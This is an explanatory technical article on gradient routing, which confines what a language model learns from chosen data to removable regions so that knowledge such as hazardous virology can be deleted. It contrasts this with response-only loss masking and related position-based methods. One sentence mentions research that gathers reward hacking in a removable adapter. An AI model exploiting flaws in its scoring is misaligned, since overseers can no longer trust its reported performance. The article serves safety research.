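# Gradient routing in language models, and how it differs from restricting gradients by instruction and response position

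## Background: how training updates a language model

Gradient routing trains a neural network so that the kind of text in a training example determines which parameters that example can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a way to gather a capability, such as knowledge of virology, in a known region of the network that a developer can later delete. Other methods restrict training by a token's position in a conversation. The most common approach is to train a chat model on the assistant's responses but not on the user's instructions. "Position-based restriction" and "structure-based gradient restriction" describe this family of methods, but neither names a single established method.

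Gradient routing and position-based restriction both intervene in the calculation that turns a model's prediction errors into changes to its parameters.

### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer, its position in a fixed list of tokens called the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

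Training uses text in which the next token is already known. The target at each position is the token that follows, so a sequence of T tokens supplies T − 1 predictions to score, as Boué (2025) explains in *Deep learning for pedestrians*. The score for one prediction, its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Take the sentence "The virus enters the cell" and suppose that each word is one token. If the model receives the first four words and gives "cell" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. Over a whole sequence the loss is

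$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, or weights: the adjustable numbers inside it. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, put their number in modern models at between a billion and a trillion.

A training step has two halves. In the forward pass, the model computes its predictions and the loss. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation goes through the same operations in reverse order and uses the chain rule of calculus to find a gradient for each parameter. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. An optimizer then moves each parameter a small way in the opposite direction:

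$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Adam, the standard optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. A training example still affects the weights only through its gradient.

This procedure doesn't assign subjects to particular places in the network. Nearly every parameter affects nearly every prediction, so nearly every parameter receives a gradient from every example. There are small exceptions, such as the table of input vectors for tokens, where Boué's derivation shows that only the rows for tokens that occur in the text receive gradients. Otherwise, training on a page about vaccine manufacture adjusts the same billions of parameters as training on a page about cricket, each time in the direction that lowers the loss on that page.

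### Inside a Transformer block

Most current language models are Transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each block then adds to the vector at every position in the text. Researchers call these running sums the residual stream.

A block has two main parts. The attention layer moves information between positions. At each position it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values. Several such calculations, called attention heads, run side by side. The other part, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), acts on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, often called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function and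 projects the result back to the original size. If h is the residual stream on entry, and leaving aside a rescaling step before each layer, the block computes

$$z = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h' = z + \mathrm{MLP}(z)$$

Amo Alonso and Pavone note that attention is the only one of these operations that carries information from one position to another. It therefore carries gradients between positions in the opposite direction. An error in the prediction at position 9 produces gradients for the vectors computed at positions 1 to 8. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so correcting them for an error at one position changes the calculation at all positions.

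In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) divide the gradient into three parts for any chosen position and layer. The first part comes from predicting the next token. The second comes from later predictions that use the chosen position through attention. The third reaches the shared weights by paths that bypass the chosen position's vector. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

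### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge general corpus, and it acquires most of its knowledge here. Developers may divide the stage further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes a general data mix, then a "midtraining" mix of high-quality data, and a collection of long scientific documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Pretraining documents have no marked division into request and reply, so the training program treats even a forum page with a question and an answer as one run of tokens.

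Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues training on a much smaller set of example conversations. At this stage, the text first has an instruction part and a response part. Developers write each conversation in a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens show where a message begins and which role it belongs to. In the pipeline that *EngGPT2* (2026) documents, the developers introduce the final template, with its system, user and assistant roles, during SFT. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, put one marker before each user message, another before each assistant response and an end-of-text marker after the response. With such markers, a program can tell instruction tokens from response tokens without analyzing their content. The model still learns by next-token prediction, though usually only the response tokens count in the loss.

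Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually the last stage of training. The model generates responses to prompts, a reward function scores them, and training changes the weights to raise the expected score. The reward may represent human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. RL still uses the chat template, so the text is still divided into instruction and response. But the model generates the responses during training, so developers cannot sort them by content in advance, as they could with a pretraining corpus.

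### The problem of unwanted knowledge

Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at biology in general but lacks the part of biology that would help someone build a weapon. The two are hard to separate because, for example, manufacturing vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). Researchers call the text that teaches a capability that should be removable the forget data, and the text that teaches capabilities that should stay the retain data. Here the forget data might be a collection of virology papers and the retain data everything else.

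The most direct remedy is data filtering, which removes the forget data before training begins. Developers already do this for models of biological sequences. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), language models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training aimed at restoring the missing knowledge.

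Filtering has two drawbacks, though. First, it produces a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge for every user, including a vaccine laboratory with good reason to want it. Roland and colleagues point out that each additional combination of capabilities would need its own training run. Second, weapons and general biology overlap in subject matter. Cloud and colleagues argue that if a developer filters only text about weapons, the model might still learn enough about them from general biology sources, while a filter broad enough to prevent this could leave the model useless for biology.

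The alternative is to train on everything and remove the unwanted part afterwards. The developer could do this by ablation, which means deleting a region of the network or setting it to zero, if the unwanted part sat in one known region, but ordinary training doesn't confine it to one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that individual facts exist as patterns across millions or billions of parameters, which also serve other knowledge, so removing one fact can damage unrelated ones. Developers also have no reliable way to locate the parameters involved. *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence that when researchers try to trace memorized passages to particular neurons, they largely find the same neurons for different passages.

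Researchers still disagree about how widely knowledge is spread through a model. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning (the removal of knowledge from an already trained model), describes experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions removed knowledge as effectively as changing carefully selected ones. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) cites work that found a large advantage for selected regions, and attributes the difference to the kind of task. According to that paper, factual knowledge, including hazardous biology, depends mostly on MLP layers. This narrows the search, but the paper also describes many facts as densely packed together in those layers, so a developer who finds the right layers still has no region that holds only the hazardous facts.

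Unlearning methods that don't locate where a model stores knowledge tend to suppress that knowledge rather than remove it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that further training can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, and that data filtering is harder to undo. In the talk *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) warned that penalizing a model during training for correct predictions on certain data can also leave the capability in place and only stop the model from showing it on that data.

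One experiment suggests that controlling how a model arranges its knowledge in the first place is worthwhile. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Under all three algorithms, for the same amount of forgetting, models lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep when it shared less internal structure with the knowledge they were meant to forget.

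### What a gradient restriction can control

Two common tools let training change one part of a network and leave another alone. The first, the stop-gradient, passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back. If a network computes a + b and the programmer applies a stop-gradient to b, the sum stays the same, but this calculation trains only the weights that produced a. In the programming library PyTorch, the operation is called detach().

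The other tool is the adapter, a small set of new parameters that a developer adds to an existing model and trains while the rest stays frozen. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, in the form that *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives:

$$W = W_0 + \tilde{\alpha} B A$$

Training changes only A and B, and α̃ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, A and B have about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A developer could in principle train a base model on retain data alone, train an adapter on virology, and attach the adapter only for trusted users. Roland and colleagues caution that an adapter of this size may lack the capacity to learn what a model would learn in pretraining.

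A gradient restriction can control which tokens count in the loss, which parameters may change, and which positions gradients may flow through.

Loss masking controls the tokens. It multiplies each token's term in the loss by a weight mₜ, usually 0 or 1:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token with weight 0 is no longer a prediction target, but it remains in the input as context. Gradients from the loss on later tokens with nonzero weight still flow back through its position and can change any parameter in the network.

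To control the parameters, the training program can multiply the gradient by a mask M, with a 1 for each parameter that may change and a 0 for each that may not:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, (M \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. When a developer trains an adapter on a frozen model, the mask M stays the same throughout training. In gradient routing, M depends on the text, so training on a virology paper can update one region while training on a page about cricket updates the others. A parameter that the mask keeps from changing can still contribute to the prediction. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compares its version of gradient routing to LoRA because, on forget data, the whole network computes the output but only the designated part is updated.

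A programmer can restrict gradients between positions by applying a stop-gradient to the attention keys and values that come from other positions. Information still moves forward through the text, but an error at one position no longer sends gradients back to the calculations at earlier ones. Rofin and colleagues used a toy task to show how this can impair learning. Each sequence began with random tokens, and the model then had to produce the tokens that had most often followed the token "A". To succeed, it had to record at each early position whether the preceding token was "A". This record did not help predict the next random token, so the model could learn to make it only from errors later in the sequence. With gradients between positions blocked, the two-layer models failed to learn the task. The block does not reserve any parameters for a particular subject, because the model uses the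 same weights at every position and each position's own errors still update them.

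## How gradient routing sends an update to chosen parameters

In October 2024, Cloud and colleagues described a general form of gradient routing. They weight each path that a gradient can take back through the network, and these weights can differ between pieces of training data. They use "route X to Y" to mean that data X updates only region Y of the network.

### The routed derivative

The definition starts from the computational graph, a diagram of every operation in the forward pass. Each node in the graph is one quantity, such as a parameter, the output of a neuron or, at the very end, the loss L. An edge runs from node v to node u if the calculation of u uses v directly, and u is then a child of v. Ordinary backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to each node by adding up the contributions that arrive through the node's children. Gradient routing multiplies each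 contribution by a weight:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \mathrm{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u} \, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}, \qquad \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial L} = 1$$

Here zᵢ is the i-th data point, which can be a document or a single token. The tilde distinguishes a routed derivative from the true one. The last factor in the sum, ∂u/∂v, is an ordinary derivative, the rate at which u changes when v changes slightly. The edge from v to u has a weight α for each data point i, and all the weights for one data point make up its gradient route. The second equation gives the starting value at the loss, and the first then applies to every other node in turn.

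If every α is 1, the first equation is the chain rule and the routed derivative equals the true one. A weight of 0 cuts an edge, and a weight of 0.5 halves the gradient passing through it. Weights multiply along a path, so a single 0 removes that path's entire contribution. A negative weight reverses the gradient, which pushes the parameters behind it towards a higher loss on that data. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used weights as low as −0.75 on the neurons that were not meant to learn from forget tokens.

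Storing a separate weight for every edge and every data point would take far too much memory, so a developer sorts the data into a few groups, such as forget and retain, and gives each group one route. Nearly all the weights in a route are 1, and the others apply to a small set of edges, such as the outputs of certain neurons. This adds about one multiplication per masked number, which is negligible compared with the matrix multiplications in a Transformer.

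### The method in code

A few lines of PyTorch are enough when the masks apply to the outputs of whole layers. Apart from the variable names, this is the implementation that Cloud and colleagues give:

```python
def forward(self, h, masks):
    for block, m in zip(self.blocks, masks):
        out = block(h)
        h = m * out + (1 - m) * out.detach()
    return h
```

For each layer, the program computes the output `out` as usual, then splits it into two shares: `m * out`, and `(1 - m) * out` computed from a detached copy that blocks gradients (a stop-gradient). The shares add up to `out`, so the next layer receives the same input as it would without routing. In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the first share, which multiplies it by `m`.

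Suppose one entry of the output is 4. With m = 1, the line gives 4 + 0 = 4 and the whole gradient passes. With m = 0, it gives 0 + 4 = 4 and no gradient passes. With m = −0.75, it gives −3 + 7 = 4 and the gradient is multiplied by −0.75. The mask can hold a different number for each entry of the vector and for each token, so tokens in the same batch can have different routes.

For given weights and text, the model makes the same prediction and has the same loss with or without routing. Routing changes only which weights get updated. Training still rewards the model for predicting the next word of a virology paper, whereas some other methods penalize correct predictions on forget data. Cloud and colleagues call their approach mechanistic supervision because the labels influence the model's internal structure without changing the training objective.

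The routed derivative is no longer the true gradient of the loss, so a step along it may lower the loss less than an ordinary step of the same size, or even raise it.

### Routing one word to one number

In the simplest demonstration in a language model, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, " California" (with its leading space), to the first number (entry 0) in the residual stream. The model had 20 layers and 303 million parameters, and they trained it on about 5.9 billion tokens of educational web text.

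In the sentence "She moved to California", the model predicts " California" at the position of "to". At every such position, the training program set the gradient to zero for all entries of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 except entry 0. The error in predicting " California" could therefore change the weights that produced the residual stream in those layers only through their effect on entry 0. The program left the gradient unchanged at positions where the model had to predict any other token.

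The model's output matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with that token's vector. After training, the researchers ranked the vocabulary by how closely each vector lined up with entry 0. " California" came first, followed by "California" without the space, " Californ", " Oregon", " Colorado", " Texas", " Florida", " Arizona", " Sacramento" and " Los". The top 300 also included " Berkeley", " Yosemite", " Schwarzenegger" and " almonds", along with some apparent noise such as "villain". Of all these tokens, the program had routed only " California". Cloud and colleagues take this as evidence of absorption, the tendency of a region trained on labelled data to take up related unlabelled data.

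They could then steer the model by changing one number. The California direction happened to be the negative one, so they added −30 to entry 0 after layer 10 and had the model generate text. None of the five unsteered samples they print mentions California, but four of the five steered ones do, with passages on wine, farming and state budgets. The fifth is about the vagus nerve. The steered text is also less coherent, and one sample includes the sentence "California belongs to California State." Earlier steering methods add a vector with a value for every entry of the residual stream, and researchers have to find that vector after training.

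The ranking is weaker evidence than it may appear. Language models generally give related words similar output vectors, so once the vector for " California" points along entry 0, the vector for " Oregon" is likely to point partly in the same direction. The researchers also steered the model with entry 0 rather than deleting it, so the experiment does not show how much information about California the rest of the network held.

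Gradients could also bypass the mask, because attention carries them from the masked position to earlier ones. In the example, part of the error at "to" can travel back to "She" and "moved", where no mask applies, and can update any weights there. Cloud and colleagues call their token-by-token routing naive but surprisingly effective, and expect some problems to need routes that depend on the whole sequence.

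In an experiment on images, researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other half. To test the separation, they trained a new decoder that saw only the half meant for 5 to 9. Its average error was 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on the digits 0 to 4, which it could only reproduce as a nearly constant blur.

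This result depended on an extra penalty in the loss that pushed the 32 numbers towards zero. In a version with a separate main decoder for each group of digits, removing the penalties reduced the test decoder's error on 0 to 4 from 0.33 to 0.09, so the separation disappeared. A network trained only on 5 to 9, with no penalty and no routing, also produced numbers from which a decoder could reconstruct 0 to 4, so stray updates were not the cause. Handwritten digits share strokes and curves, so features learned from one group also describe the other. Routing determines which data can change a region, but the region can still acquire a capability if the data that reaches it also trains that capability.

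### Masking activations or masking parameters

The California mask acted on the outputs of layers, which makes it an activation mask. A parameter mask acts on the gradients of the weights themselves. The two sound nearly interchangeable, but they give different updates, as a network with three parameters can show:

$$h = a \cdot x, \qquad y = h + c \cdot (b \cdot h)$$

This is a simplified Transformer block. The parameter a stands for an earlier layer that writes h to the residual stream. The MLP layer reads h, and its first matrix, b, produces the hidden unit b·h. Its second matrix, c, often called the down-projection, turns the hidden unit into an output, which the block adds to h to give y. Let x = 1, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, so that y = 7, and let the derivative of the loss with respect to y be 1. Suppose the current example is forget data, which may update a but not b or c.

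| | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Gradient for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Activation mask on b·h | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Parameter mask on b and c | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, a affects y through two paths. The direct path contributes 1 to the gradient for a, and the path through the MLP layer contributes 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 7. The gradient for b is c·h = 3, and the gradient for c is the value of the hidden unit, 2.

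The activation mask stops the gradient at the hidden unit. This protects b, as intended, but it also cuts the path through the MLP layer to a, so the gradient for a falls from 7 to 1 even though a was supposed to learn. The mask also fails to protect c, which was not supposed to learn. Because c comes after the hidden unit in the forward pass, the gradient reaches c before it reaches the mask, and c still receives its full gradient of 2.

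The activation mask can also give the gradient the wrong sign. If c were −3, the true gradient for a would be 1 − 6 = −5, so training should raise a. With the mask, the gradient would still be 1, so training would lower a and increase the loss.

The parameter mask gives the intended result. The program computes all three gradients as usual, then sets those for b and c to zero. The gradient for a remains 7 because backpropagation still passes through the MLP layer, even though the weights along that path do not change. In the general formula, the activation mask puts a 0 on the edge that leaves b·h, while the parameter mask puts a 0 on the edges that leave b and c.

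Shilov and colleagues gave two reasons for moving from activation masks to parameter masks in 2025. Activation masks alter the gradients of all the remaining parameters, which disrupts training, and they let forget data update the down-projections in the MLP and attention layers. In their method, forget data updates only the reserved attention heads and MLP units in each block.

They compared the variants by training models on Wikipedia and trying to remove knowledge of biology. Each variant reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in the blocks where it applied masks. The 2024 version, which used activation masks, wasted much of its computation, since its final losses on biology and on other subjects were close to those of a model trained without the biology articles when that model was only 20% of the way through training. The parameter-mask version gave the best trade-off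 between removing knowledge of biology and retaining other knowledge.

That comparison changes two things at once, because the 2024 version also left some layers without any mask. Another variant isolates one of the faults by using parameter masks but letting forget data update the down-projections. It ended with a lower loss on the subjects to be kept, but for a given loss on those subjects, it removed less biology knowledge than the full mask did. So the leak through c in the small example seems to matter in a real network too.

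Activation masks have a practical advantage. Every token has its own activations, so a program can easily apply a different mask to each token. A parameter's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a batch (the examples that share one training step), and a program can't separate the forget tokens' contribution after the summing. The simplest solution is to put only one kind of text in each batch and choose which parameters to update batch by batch, as Roland and colleagues do.

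Adam can still move a parameter for a while after its gradient becomes zero, because it uses a running average of earlier gradients. Weight decay, which routinely shrinks all the weights a little, moves it too. Following Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues give each group of parameters its own optimizer, so a program can skip the step for one group altogether.

### Switching parts off in the forward pass

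The 2024 method uses the whole network for every prediction but can limit each update to chosen parameters. Cloud and colleagues describe this as separating where learning happens from where computation happens. Several related methods also switch parts of the network on and off in the forward pass.

DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes furthest in this direction. It replaces each MLP layer with separate MLPs, called experts, one for each domain of text. A medical paper, for example, passes only through the medical expert. Each expert therefore learns from less data and cannot build on what the others have learned. According to Cloud and colleagues, this also prevents absorption, because an expert that is switched off cannot contribute to a prediction, so the others still have to learn the same thing.

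More recent designs combine the two approaches. Shilov and colleagues leave the forward pass alone on forget data. On text that they are confident is retain data, they set the reserved region to zero during the forward pass, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Roland and colleagues add a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer, next to a large core that is always active. The output of a layer is

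$$h_{\mathrm{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\mathrm{in}})$$

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. For a batch of virology papers the core and the virology module are active and the other modules are off. The virology module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it only some of the time. A setting chosen by the developer fixes how often.

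Switching a module off in the forward pass also stops it from learning. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) proves this for mixture-of-experts networks, and the same reasoning applies to the formula above. The parameters of module i appear only in the term mᵢEᵢ(h), so by the chain rule their gradient contains the factor mᵢ and is exactly 0 when mᵢ is 0.

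The effect of switching off part of a model depends on which part it is and on which text it is switched off. In the Wikipedia comparison, Shilov and colleagues also tried a variant that switched off the retain region whenever the model read forget data. This kept forget data from updating most of the retain region, but it changed the model's predictions and therefore the gradients of all the parameters that were still learning. Like activation masks, the variant had the flaw of still updating the down-projections, and it used computation less efficiently than filtering out the biology articles.

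### How this differs from mixture-of-experts models

The word "routing" already had another meaning in machine learning. Many large language models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small network called the router scores a set of experts for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. This is mainly to save computation, because most of the model's parameters stay idle for any given token. An expert learns only from the tokens that pass through it, which can closely resemble gradient routing.

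Gradient routing differs from a mixture-of-experts model mainly in who chooses the route. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router learns its choices from the same loss as the rest of the network and keeps making them whenever the model is in use. A developer can't predict which expert will learn virology, and several may share it. Roland and colleagues cite research in which learned routers did not reliably separate subjects. In gradient routing, the developer assigns the region before training, and the label on the data determines the route. Roland and colleagues stress that their own system has no learned router and makes no choices token by token. A model trained by the 2024 method needs no router after training.

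| Design | Parts active in the forward pass | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, forget token | The whole network | The reserved neurons and whatever the masks leave open |
| Shilov and colleagues, forget data | The whole network | The reserved region only |
| Shilov and colleagues, confident retain data | Everything except the reserved region | Everything except the reserved region |
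| Roland and colleagues, virology batch | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core sometimes |
| DEMix, medical paper | The medical expert and the shared layers | The medical expert and the shared layers |
| Mixture of experts, any token | The experts that the router picks, and the shared layers | Those experts, the router and the shared layers |

The two kinds of routing can work together. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to walk to two kinds of square on a grid, using one expert for each kind and a learned gate that mixed their outputs. They got stable results only when they used both the learned gate and gradient routing. With the gate alone, the experts did not reliably specialize. When they fixed the gate at an equal mix and used only gradient routing, the experts began to specialize early, but on average the effect faded as training continued.

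### The choice of label

In the formula for the routed derivative, the index i identifies a data point, and the route for that point is a list of numbers. The developer can assign those numbers by any property that the training program can look up, not just the subject of the text.

The experiments route updates by various properties of the training data. The California model used the identity of the next token, and the image network used the digit in the picture. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses the source of the text. Each source, such as a single article, has an identifier, from which the program generates a pseudo-random selection of neurons. The program switches these neurons on in the forward pass when the model trains on that source. The selection carries no information about content, so two articles on the same subject get unrelated selections. *Gradient Routing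 Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses behaviour, and gathers reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) in an adapter that the developer can remove.

A token's position works as a label too. In fact, the common ways of restricting gradients by position are special cases of the formula. Each predicted token's term in the loss, ℓₜ, has an edge to the total. Suppose that the weight on this edge is mₜ, with 0 for instruction tokens and 1 for response tokens, and that all other weights are 1. The routed gradient for the parameters θ is then

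$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial \theta} = \sum_t m_t \, \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta}$$

which is exactly the gradient that loss masking produces. Blocking gradients between positions also fits the formula, with weights of 0 on the edges that lead from the keys and values of earlier positions into the attention layer at later ones.

A developer could also use position to choose parameters, by routing updates from instruction tokens to one region and updates from response tokens to another. Deleting the first region would then target whatever the model had learned from predicting instructions, regardless of topic, so gathering virology knowledge in one region would require labels based on whether the text is about virology.

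## How gradients are restricted by instruction and response position

Methods that restrict gradients by position all use a token's place in the conversation to determine how it affects training. Researchers designed most of them to improve a model's answers or save computation, and few to remove knowledge. The most common method only changes which predictions count in the loss. Stricter methods block gradients between parts of a conversation or give each part its own parameters. In reinforcement learning, a similar restriction can separate a model's reasoning from its final answer.

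### Training on the response only

Response-only loss, the usual choice in supervised fine-tuning, is loss masking that counts only the assistant's responses. Wang and colleagues count the tokens that come after each assistant marker and before the next user marker. With a mask m, the loss averaged over response tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t \text{ belongs to a response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

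If a user asks for the capital of France and the assistant answers "Paris", the question's tokens have weight 0 in the loss, while "Paris" and the end-of-text marker after it have weight 1. Training on the marker teaches the model to stop. In a longer conversation, the tokens of every assistant response have weight 1, and earlier responses also serve as context for later ones.

In PyTorch this takes two lines, because the standard loss function skips any target with the label −100:

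```python
labels = input_ids.clone()
labels[~is_response] = -100
```

The usual argument for the mask is that a chat model should answer questions, not write them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a loss on the prompt wastes gradient signal and can make the model memorize prompts. The prompts' share of the loss depends on the data. Going by the average lengths that Wang and colleagues list, prompts in Flan V2, a collection of language tasks, are about 11 times as long as the answers, so without a mask more than nine tenths of the loss terms would come from prompts. In ShareGPT, a set of user-shared conversations, about one sixth would.

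The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), which summarizes a Hugging Face guide to training language models, reports small but consistent gains from masking the loss so that only assistant tokens count. The gains were clearest on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Other experiments have found that training on instructions can help. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) computed the loss on instructions as well as responses, leaving out only the fixed template tokens. They called this Instruction Modelling and used it to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on seven datasets. Compared with response-only training, it raised the average score on 18 standard language tasks by 0.5 to 2.5 points for all seven datasets. It also raised the win rate for six of the seven on AlpacaEval 1.0,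 where another model judges answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

The most striking result, an improvement of more than 100% on AlpacaEval, was a rise in win rate from 4.4% to 9.8%, so the better model still lost about nine times out of ten. On the standard tasks, the original model averaged 49.3 before any fine-tuning. Response-only training lowered that average on every dataset, and Instruction Modelling raised it on only one. Instruction Modelling's advantage on these tasks was therefore mostly that it lowered the score less.

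Shi and colleagues attribute the advantage to reduced overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Their models had higher losses on the training data but lower losses on new data, and produced outputs that resembled the training examples less. The benefit was greatest when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. In both cases the responses alone give the model little to learn from.

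Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, replaced the choice between 0 and 1 with adjustable weights. Their Weighted Instruction Tuning gives prompt tokens a weight λₚ and response tokens a weight λᵣ:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda_r \sum_{t \in \text{response}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

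N is the number of tokens whose weight is not zero. Response-only loss is the case λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. The researchers tried both weights at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which gives 35 usable combinations. With each combination, they fine-tuned five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets of about 1,000, 52,000 and 150,000 examples, producing 525 fine-tuned models. They averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation.

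Response-only loss was not the best choice for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. The best weights beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. Nine of the 15 gains were below 5%, and the other six were between 10% and 20%. Mistral-7B trained on the middle-sized dataset had the largest gain, from 53.2 to 64.0, with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a response weight of 0.4.

A developer should probably expect somewhat smaller gains than these. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 weight combinations by the same scores that they report, and response-only loss was one of the 35, so the gain could not be negative. Some combinations are also nearly equivalent, because multiplying both weights by the same number only rescales the loss, and Adam largely cancels the rescaling. Under Adam, a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 0.4 should therefore train almost the same model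 as the conventional 0 and 1.

This overlap has less effect on the evidence for a nonzero prompt weight. Counting each benchmark separately, the best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 cases and zero in the other 32. It averaged 0.48 for IFEval and 0.17 for a set of hard reasoning tasks. In many cases, training a base model with loss only on the prompts still made it better at following instructions.

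### How gradients reach the instruction anyway

Response-only loss, like any loss mask, still lets gradients pass through the masked positions, though descriptions of the method can obscure this. For example, *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes gradients as propagating "solely through the response tokens", but only the loss terms are restricted to those tokens.

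A model with one weight is enough to show the path through the instruction. Let h₁ be the value computed at an instruction token and h₂ the value at a response token:

$$h_1 = w x_1, \qquad h_2 = w x_2 + k h_1$$

The same weight w acts at both positions, and k stands for attention, which brings part of h₁ forward. Let x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and k = 0.5, and let the derivative of the response loss with respect to h₂ be 1. The gradient for w is then

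$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = x_2 + k x_1 = 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$$

Half of this gradient comes through the instruction, even though the instruction has no loss of its own. If the program detaches h₁ with a stop-gradient, the second term disappears and the gradient for w is only 1. If the instruction token did have a loss, with a derivative of 1 with respect to h₁, that loss would add x₁ = 2 to the original gradient, for a total of 4.

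In *AlphaToken*, Liu, Wu and Du (2026) estimate how useful each response token is for training by counting both the gradient from the token's own loss and the gradient along this path. Gradients also flow along this path through response tokens that a developer leaves out of the loss. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) notes this for a method that computes the loss only on selected response tokens.

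To block these paths in a Transformer, a programmer can detach the instruction's keys and values in every attention layer:

```python
k = torch.where(is_response[..., None], k, k.detach())
v = torch.where(is_response[..., None], v, v.detach())
```

The boundary between instruction and response needs care because a model predicts each token at the position before it. It therefore predicts the first response token at the last token of the template, usually the end of the assistant marker. If the program counts that position as part of the instruction, gradients from the loss on later response tokens can no longer flow back through the keys and values computed there.

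Detaching also makes the gradient inaccurate, because it treats h₁ as fixed even though the same weights still process the instruction. Suppose k is −1 in the small example. The true gradient for w is then 1 − 2 = −1, so training should raise w. With h₁ detached, the gradient is 1, so training lowers w. Lowering w also changes h₁, and the loss goes up.

### Fine-tuning with a detached prompt

A developer can avoid that error by keeping the instruction's values fixed during training. *PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of a model. A frozen base model reads the prompt and stores its keys and values in memory (the KV cache). The second copy, which is the only one trained, uses this cache to write the response. Since the cache doesn't depend on the weights being trained, cutting the gradient at the prompt loses nothing.

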